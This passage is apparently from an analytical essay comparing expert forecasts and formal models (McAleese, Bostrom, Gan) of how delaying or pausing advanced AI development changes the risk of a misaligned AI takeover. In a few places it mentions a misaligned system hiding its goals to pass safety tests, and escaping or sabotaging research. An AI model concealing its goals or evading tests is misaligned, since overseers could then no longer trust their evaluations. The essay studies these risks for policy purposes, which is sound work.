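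Besides more time, Plan A has far more researchers and computing power for safety work. Lifland's comparison allows for 200 researcher-years of safety work in Plan D and a million in Plan A. Six years at Plan D's staffing would supply only 1,200, so Plan A has more than 800 times as many as extra time alone would provide. For computing power used for safety, the same calculation gives a factor of more than 30,000. These resources partly depend on time, since nobody could train that many researchers or build that many data centres in a year. But Lifland gives no estimate for a six-year takeoff period with today's small safety teams.

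The governments also differ between the plans. If the United States and China let inspectors into each other's data centres, they have already shown unusual competence and concern about AI. They would probably handle the dangers better than racing governments would in the same number of years.

Comparing the two versions of Plan B could be a cleaner test of whether extra time reduces the risk. Physical attacks on China's programme give a takeoff period of about three years, and attacks limited to computers and supply chains give about two. Lifland scored the two versions separately, but Hamamoto's table merges them into one row with a 50 percent risk. That figure would mean the third year doesn't reduce the risk, but Lifland may not have given both versions the same score.

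Even if time by itself accounted for only a tenth of Lifland's 47-point drop, the effect would be substantial. Going from one year to six is about 2.6 doublings, so the full drop is about 18 points per doubling, and a tenth of that is nearly two points. The commenter under Soares's post suggested half a point to a point per doubling.

Lifland's risk estimate falls with every step from D to A, and falls fastest per month at the beginning. None of the forecasters describes a long stretch with no improvement and then a sudden drop. The benefit looks gradual, though a threshold at an unknown point could produce the same figures.

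Kokotajlo seems more inclined to believe in a threshold. He says that a few months, or even a year, is probably not enough. But he puts a 20-point gap between Plans D and C, so he does think a modest slowdown has some value, at least when a careful company carries it out.

By Greenblatt's estimates, most of the benefit seems to come early. None of the authors who gave estimates puts the risk of a misaligned takeover under Plan A below 19 percent, and Greenblatt puts it at about 20 percent under Plan C. Taken literally, these figures mean that about five more years would barely reduce the risk. It is hard to believe Greenblatt thinks so, since he helped write a plan to gain those years. The figures also come from different parts of the scenario and its supplements, which may define the plans differently. Kokotajlo's estimate of 15 percent for total catastrophe under Plan A doesn't fit the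 authors' range of 19 to 30 percent either. Differences of a few percentage points between these estimates are probably too small to mean anything.

Scher and colleagues propose a halt that would end when researchers have solved the problem, rather than on a set date. This fits best with the view that the benefit of delay comes at a threshold, though they don't rule out a gradual benefit.

### Surveys that leave out the date

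Other forecasters put the overall risk much lower. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which in 2022 put the chance of a misaligned takeover by 2100 at 25 percent. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperforms people at every task.

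Lifland estimates that Plan A would remove a little under two-thirds of the risk he expects under Plan D. If the risk under Plan D were 10 percent, the same proportional reduction would be about six percentage points, and achieving it would require a treaty that would reshape the world economy.

These surveys can't show whether the respondents would expect that reduction, because none of the figures is conditional on when advanced AI arrives. One researcher may answer 10 percent because they think the risk is 18 percent if advanced AI arrives by 2035 and 2 percent if it arrives later. Another may think the risk is 10 percent whatever the date. Only the first has a reason to want more time, but the surveys record the same answer for both.

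A survey that asked people for the risk given arrival in 2028, 2035 and 2050 would not measure the effect of a delay, because a late arrival is partly a sign that AI was hard to build. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* argues that if advanced AI takes a long time to arrive, progress after the automation of AI research will probably be slower too, and AI will already have been deeply integrated into the economy for a while.

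Suppose a forecaster gives a 40 percent risk if advanced AI arrives in 2030 and 15 percent if it arrives in 2050. If governments held back an AI that was ready in 2030, the risk would not necessarily fall by 25 points, because the delay wouldn't make the AI any harder to improve once development resumed. It would be better to ask forecasters how the risk would change if developers could build advanced AI in 2030 but governments made them wait until 2035, with the same safety budget and oversight.

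## What formal models say about delay and risk

A formal model specifies how the risk changes over time, so the value of a delay can be calculated from it. A forecaster, by contrast, can estimate that a delay would cut the risk by 20 percentage points without explaining how. Anyone can check the model's calculation, but the result depends on how fast safety research lowers the risk, which nobody has measured. The modellers had to guess that rate, try a range of values or rely on someone else's judgment.

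### One percentage point a year

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, asks whether delaying superintelligence would raise or lower the total chance of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing one. He reasons that the chance might be 90 percent or more without any alignment research, and that researchers had done some, but not much. He then guesses that each year of alignment research removes about one percentage point of risk, so solving the problem would take about 50 years.

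A year's delay therefore gains one percentage point. Using estimates from a book by Ord, he puts the combined risk from nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and similar threats at about 0.003 percent a year, some 300 times smaller than the gain. If these were the only other dangers, he thinks people could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without adding much risk.

New technologies are a more serious problem. On the same estimates, engineered pandemics and other inventions, including ones nobody has thought of yet, have roughly an 8 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and an aligned superintelligence might help people survive them. If that risk were spread evenly over the century, a year's delay would add about 0.08 points of it, a twelfth of what alignment research removes. But the risk may be uneven, and a delay that lets a dangerous new technology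 arrive before superintelligence could add far more risk than a delay in a decade when none arrives. McAleese concludes that slowing AI lowers the total risk if these other dangers are fairly small or shrinking, and may raise it if they are larger than the risk from AI or growing.

The weakest part of the model is its assumption that risk falls by a steady one percentage point a year. McAleese expects researchers to solve the easier problems first, which would slow progress, but he also expects more researchers to join and their work to become more relevant as the design of advanced AI becomes clearer. He guesses that these effects roughly cancel out. He adds that even if progress is uneven, its average rate will still be linear. But every path that takes the risk from 50 percent to zero in 50 years has the same average rate, even one where the risk doesn't change until the fiftieth year,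 so a government can't use the average to work out how much the next year would reduce the risk.

### When waiting stops being worthwhile

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) cites a minimal model from 2021 that balances the same two dangers without assuming steady progress. In this model, the chance of success is the chance that humanity survives until it launches a superintelligence, multiplied by the chance that the launch is safe. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the background hazard, which is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes.

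Suppose the risk from AI starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, while the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year. The first year of waiting raises the chance of a safe launch from 50 percent to 55, a proportional gain of 10 percent, which is a hundred times the background hazard. Once the risk from AI is down to 5 percent, another year raises the chance from 95 percent to 95.5, a proportional gain of about half a percent. The gain equals the background hazard when the risk from AI is about 1 percent, which takes a little under 40 years.

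If the background hazard stays constant, people should eventually launch even if the AI remains very dangerous, because they would otherwise die out sooner or later. People who face a larger background hazard should accept a larger risk from AI. A government that cares only about its own survival, and thinks it has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed each year, would launch when the risk from AI was about 9 percent, though the rest of the world would prefer it to wait.

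Under McAleese's assumptions, the same rule implies waiting the full 50 years, since reducing the risk by one percentage point a year is always worth far more than 0.003 percent. The answers differ because the yearly gain stays constant under those assumptions but shrinks as the risk falls if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The one-tenth figure is only an illustration, and we can't determine from a model this simple which pattern alignment research follows.

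### Counting the people who die while waiting

Bostrom also assumes that the risk falls by a constant proportion each year. If it starts at p₀ and falls by a fraction g each year, then after t years it is

p₀ × (1 − g)^t.

If the risk falls by a tenth each year, a 50 percent risk becomes 45 percent after one year, about 30 percent after five and 17 percent after ten. This calculation assumes the gradual benefit described in the introduction rather than deriving it.

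The rest of Bostrom's model concerns when people should launch, which depends on what they value. He considers only the interests of people alive today. They have about 40 years left to live on average, and he assumes that an aligned superintelligence could extend that to about 1,400 years by curing ageing and disease. If people had to choose between launching at once and never launching, launching would raise their life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone were below 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years.

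When people can wait for a safer launch, some of them die in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (2.5 percent), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (about 0.07 percent), and r the continuous rate at which the risk falls, which is −ln(1 − g). The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If the risk is already below this level, people should launch immediately. The table applies his formula to three starting risks.

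| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay from a 20% risk | From a 50% risk | From an 80% risk | Risk at which waiting should end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14 years | 69% |
| 5% | None | 8.8 years | 18 years | 32% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, while rates in between favour the longest delays. If the risk falls by 90 percent a year, researchers have done most of what they can within two years. If it falls by 1 percent a year, waiting saves too few people to make up for those who die of other causes in the meantime.

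A delay can make AI safer even where the table lists the optimal delay as zero. If a 50 percent risk falls by 1 percent a year, a ten-year wait lowers it to about 45 percent. Under Bostrom's formula, the wait isn't worthwhile because about 22 percent of the people now alive would die during those ten years.

In the minimal model, the best launch date depends heavily on what one values, even when the risk falls at the same rate. If a 50 percent risk falls by a tenth each year, someone who cares only about humanity's survival waits nearly 40 years and launches at a risk of about 1 percent, while someone who counts only the lives of people now alive waits nine years and launches at 19 percent. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work, but notes that even very long delays can be best for them if those delays make extinction less likely.

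His answer also depends on how people value time and the quality of their lives. If they discount future benefits by 3 percent a year, the best delay in the same example rises from 9.4 years to 11.3. If they also expect life after a successful launch to be twice as good as it is now, the best delay falls to 6.7 years. Neither change affects the risk on any given date, so his conclusion is not evidence that extra time does little for safety.

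### A burst of progress at the end

Bostrom's first model assumes a constant rate of progress, which leaves out the possibility that later time is more valuable, so he builds a second model with several phases. In Phase 1, the AI that will eventually be launched doesn't exist yet, and researchers have to study weaker systems or work on theory. In Phase 2, developers have built it but not yet deployed it widely, so researchers can run the actual system under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to speed up their work.

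He expects this to bring a "safety windfall", followed by diminishing returns. Progress in Phase 2 is very fast for weeks or months, fast for about a year, and then close to the Phase 1 rate for several years. After that, only slow, fundamental research remains.

The table shows an illustrative version, in which the risk is 50 percent when Phase 2 begins.

| Part of the pause | Rate at which risk falls | Risk at the end | Points removed |
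|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | 90% a year | 28% | 22 |
| Next year | 50% a year | 14% | 14 |
| Next 5 years | 10% a year | 8% | 6 |

An extra year in Phase 1 could also help. If the risk fell by 10 percent that year, it would be 45 percent instead of 50 at the start of Phase 2, and a tenth lower at every later point. For people who planned to launch after fifteen months of Phase 2, the extra year would reduce the final risk by about one and a half percentage points. If they had planned no pause, waiting through the first three months of Phase 2 would reduce it by 22 points.

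Across a wide range of assumptions, Bostrom finds that people should pause for a few months to a few years at the start of Phase 2. In many cases they should also hurry through Phase 1, because they reach the productive period sooner and fewer people die on the way. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice to hurry depends on his decision to count those deaths. If people cared only about the risk from AI, they would want a longer Phase 1 as well as the pause.

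The pause helps this much only if the windfall occurs. Bostrom gives reasons to expect one, but he chose the rates himself. He also assumes the danger from AI comes at launch, so in his model a finished system can't escape or sabotage the research while people study it. He does consider a case where death rates rise during the pause, for example because weaker AI helps people make biological weapons, and finds that this shortens the best pause.

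In another version, people don't know how dangerous the system is, so researchers test it. The initial risk could be anything from 1 to 99 percent, and researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another 20 percent. The chance of failing a test equals the system's actual risk then. People need a rule based on the results, under which they launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

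These tests are good at identifying very dangerous systems, but a system with a 20 percent risk passes 80 percent of the time and one with a 10 percent risk passes 90 percent. A pass therefore does little to tell them apart. Bostrom also assumes that more dangerous systems are more likely to fail, but if Kokotajlo is right that a capable misaligned system may hide its goals, some of the most dangerous systems could pass every time.

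### Safety knowledge and a cap on the danger

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan models the takeoff period month by month. A company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Its safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which protects people from every later system. At any moment, the hazard is

[h + k × v] × e^(−S).

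Here h is the state hazard of the most capable system at that time, k is the step hazard per unit of added capability, and v is how fast capability is rising. Both h and k grow as AI becomes more capable. Adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to S halves the hazard. If the hazards over the whole period add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75 percent probability corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

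Knowledge has smooth returns in this formula, since every extra month of research removes the same proportion of the remaining hazard. Gan then imagines that a regulator imposes a cap, c, on the hazard at any moment. Just before the takeoff period ends, the most capable system has a state hazard of h before any protection, so the company needs enough knowledge to bring h down to c. The required knowledge is ln(h/c), and gaining it takes at least

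ln(h/c) / (fastest rate of learning).

In his main scenario, h is 2.82 a month and c is 0.0492, so the company has to cut the hazard by a factor of about 57, which takes about 4.05 units of knowledge. If it puts all its computing power into safety research, it gains 0.236 units a month, which halves the hazard every 2.9 months. The full reduction therefore takes at least 17.2 months.

The table follows the state hazard of the final system as knowledge accumulates at that rate.

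| Months of learning | Hazard per month | Chance of catastrophe in a month at that hazard | Meets the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.82 | 94% | No |
| 6 | 0.69 | 50% | No |
| 12 | 0.17 | 15% | No |
| 17.2 | 0.049 | 4.8% | Yes |
| 24 | 0.010 | 1% | Yes |

In Gan's model, the first year of learning accounts for most of the reduction in the probability of a catastrophe, but it appears to achieve nothing if the only test is whether the system meets the cap. This is another way to arrive at a threshold without believing that a partly finished safeguard is useless. Soares and Yudkowsky think the risk itself barely falls until people have the necessary theory, whereas in Gan's model the risk falls throughout and the threshold comes from refusing to accept more than a certain amount of it.

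Halving the permitted hazard requires one more halving, which raises the threshold by only 2.9 months. Lower safety productivity has a much larger effect. If research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the threshold doubles to about 34 months.

The regulator in Gan's scenario also sets a deadline. At full speed the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the regulator allows at most 12 months of delay so that a rival doesn't catch up, which gives the company at most 30 months. If safety productivity is less than 0.57 times Gan's main value, no policy can meet both the cap and the deadline, even if the company spends the entire period on safety. In practice the minimum productivity is somewhat higher, because the company also has to develop the AI.

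He finds a plan that works if productivity is at least 0.69 times his main value. The company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow the original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. At 0.69, this plan reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in his full-speed scenario, but customers receive nothing for 30 months. He leaves open whether any policy would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

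### A slowdown in which nobody learns anything

Gan's formula also shows how a slowdown could increase the risk. Suppose safety research achieves nothing, and a regulator limits capability research so that takeoff lasts 30 months instead of 18. The step hazard stays the same, but people are exposed to dangerous systems for longer during takeoff, and Gan calculates that the probability of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points.

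A complete 12-month pause at the start instead lowers the probability by 4.7 points, even if nobody learns anything, because the company's computing power keeps growing while it waits. The company then moves through the later, more dangerous levels faster than it would have without the pause. The extra year with the early system adds little risk because that system is comparatively safe.

This second result goes against the usual worry that accumulated computing power makes a pause backfire. It depends on Gan's assumption that a step is equally dangerous at any speed. If developers who rush are more likely to overlook a serious problem, the faster catch-up could cancel the benefit or raise the risk. The calculation also omits what researchers might have learned from each generation of systems if it had stayed at the frontier longer.

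### When to pause

To compare early and late pauses, Gan works out what a month of learning is worth at each point. If a month adds m units of knowledge, the hazard still to come is A, and the current system has a hazard of w while the company stands still, the month reduces the total hazard by about

m × A − w.

At the start of the takeoff period, almost all the danger lies ahead and the current system is fairly safe. A one-month pause at the usual level of safety spending reduces the total hazard by about 0.117. w then rises and A shrinks, and from about month 16 a pause at that level of spending does more harm than good.

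A later pause could be better if more capable systems make safety research more productive, or if knowledge gained from early systems doesn't fully apply to later ones. Gan tests both with a 12-month pause in which the company moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety. The risk without a pause is 75 percent in every row.

| Safety productivity at the end of takeoff | Share of early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start the pause | Risk if it starts at once | Risk if it starts at the best time |
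|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| 3 times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Losing half of the early knowledge raises the final risk by about 15 points, while waiting for the best month to pause lowers it by at most about 3 points compared with pausing at once. One reason is that capability rises slowly at first in Gan's scenario. By month 9.2 in the last row, safety research is only about 22 percent more productive than at the start, and by the time it is nearly three times as productive, most of the danger has already passed. Pausing too late adds far more risk than pausing at once. With the assumptions in the first row, a pause that starts after about month 17 raises the risk instead of lowering it.

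These results differ from Bostrom's case for pausing late because the two models assume that the danger comes at different times. Gan counts only the risk during the takeoff period, which he assumes ends once developers have AI that dominates top human experts. In his main scenario, a pause at the very end therefore comes too late to reduce the risk. Bostrom assumes that the risk comes when people launch the finished system, so a pause just before launch can still protect against all of it. When Gan allows the danger to continue after the takeoff period, late delay becomes more valuable.

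Gan counts months from the point when AI can fully automate software engineering, so even his early pause, in month 0, would start later than most people would consider early. His results don't support pausing today.

The best month to start a pause also depends heavily on his other assumptions. If the takeoff period lasts 36 months instead of 18, and half of the early knowledge still applies at the end, the best start moves from month 2.1 to month 21.3. A cap on the hazard can also change the best start. With the assumptions in the last row of the table and a cap of 0.15 a month, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 satisfy the regulator. Earlier pauses don't produce enough lasting knowledge, and later ones start after the company has already broken the cap. Under the cap of 0.0492, no start month works for a 12-month pause of this kind.

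### Where the rate of progress comes from

In his main case, Gan assumes that a month of safety research at the usual level of spending removes 8.3 percent of the hazard from all later systems. He calculates this number as the productivity needed for a 12-month pause to produce the whole drop in risk from 75 percent to 40 percent in the AI Futures Project's example.

His results show what else follows if a year of delay helps that much, but they can't show that it helps, because he assumes it does. Any part of the drop in risk that comes from safer designs or stricter monitoring should not count towards research productivity.

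Suppose a year's pause alone would cut the risk only from 75 percent to 60, and the rest of the drop would come from better behaviour by the companies. Fitting the model to that judgment cuts its estimate of research productivity by more than half. With the same cap, the minimum learning time rises from 17.2 months to more than 30, so the company can no longer meet the deadline.

Gan writes that his numbers show what the AI Futures Project's example implies and are not estimates. He adds that better measurements of safety productivity would make it easier for a regulator to promise both a cap and a deadline. The other modellers have the same problem. Bostrom covers a wide range of rates instead of picking one, which is safer, but he can't say which row of his table describes the world.

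### None of the models contains a chain of steps

All four models measure progress in calendar time, but none includes a chain of dependent steps, so they don't support the argument from serial depth. McAleese recommends breaking hard problems into parts so that many researchers can work on them in parallel, though he warns that each researcher may become less productive as the field grows. The minimal model and Bostrom's models don't include researchers. Risk falls as time passes in these models, which is compatible with assuming that hiring more people would make it fall faster.

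Gan's minimum learning time most resembles a requirement that only calendar time can meet. In his main scenario, learning depends on the share of a company's computing power that goes to safety, not the amount, so doubling the number of chips leaves the minimum at 17.2 months. Raising the share from 5 percent to 100 percent makes learning only 2.7 times as fast, which is within the range economists have found for adding researchers. But these limits come from the formula he chose, and he also tests a version in which learning speeds up as computing power grows. Making research twice as productive halves the minimum in his model, but it would not necessarily halve the length of a chain of steps that each take a fixed time.

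Adding such a chain would change the results considerably. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent. Part of it remains until researchers finish a ten-year chain and then disappears, while the rest falls by 10 percent a year, as in Bostrom's model.

| Years of delay | Risk with no chain | Risk if half of it depends on the chain | Risk if all of it depends on the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
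| 1 | 45% | 47.5% | 50% |
| 5 | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 9 | 19% | 35% | 50% |
| 10 | 17% | 9% | 0% |

In the middle column, a two-year delay helps about half as much as it does without a chain. In the last column, it has no effect unless more years follow.

With a chain, people also have to compare whole delays instead of deciding one year at a time, as they would under the minimal model's rule for when to launch. That rule weighs the harm from waiting one more year against the benefit. If all the risk depends on the chain, the first year of waiting does a little harm and has no benefit, so anyone following the rule would launch immediately at a risk of 50 percent. Waiting ten years would remove that risk entirely but carry about a 1 percent chance of extinction from other causes.

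Adding a chain of serial steps to Gan's model would give the company a second minimum time alongside the 17.2 months, and it would have to meet the longer of the two. A one-year chain would change nothing. With a five-year chain, the company could not finish within 30 months, however productive its safety research was. Evidence that research was twice as productive as expected would then help only if it showed that the steps themselves took less time.
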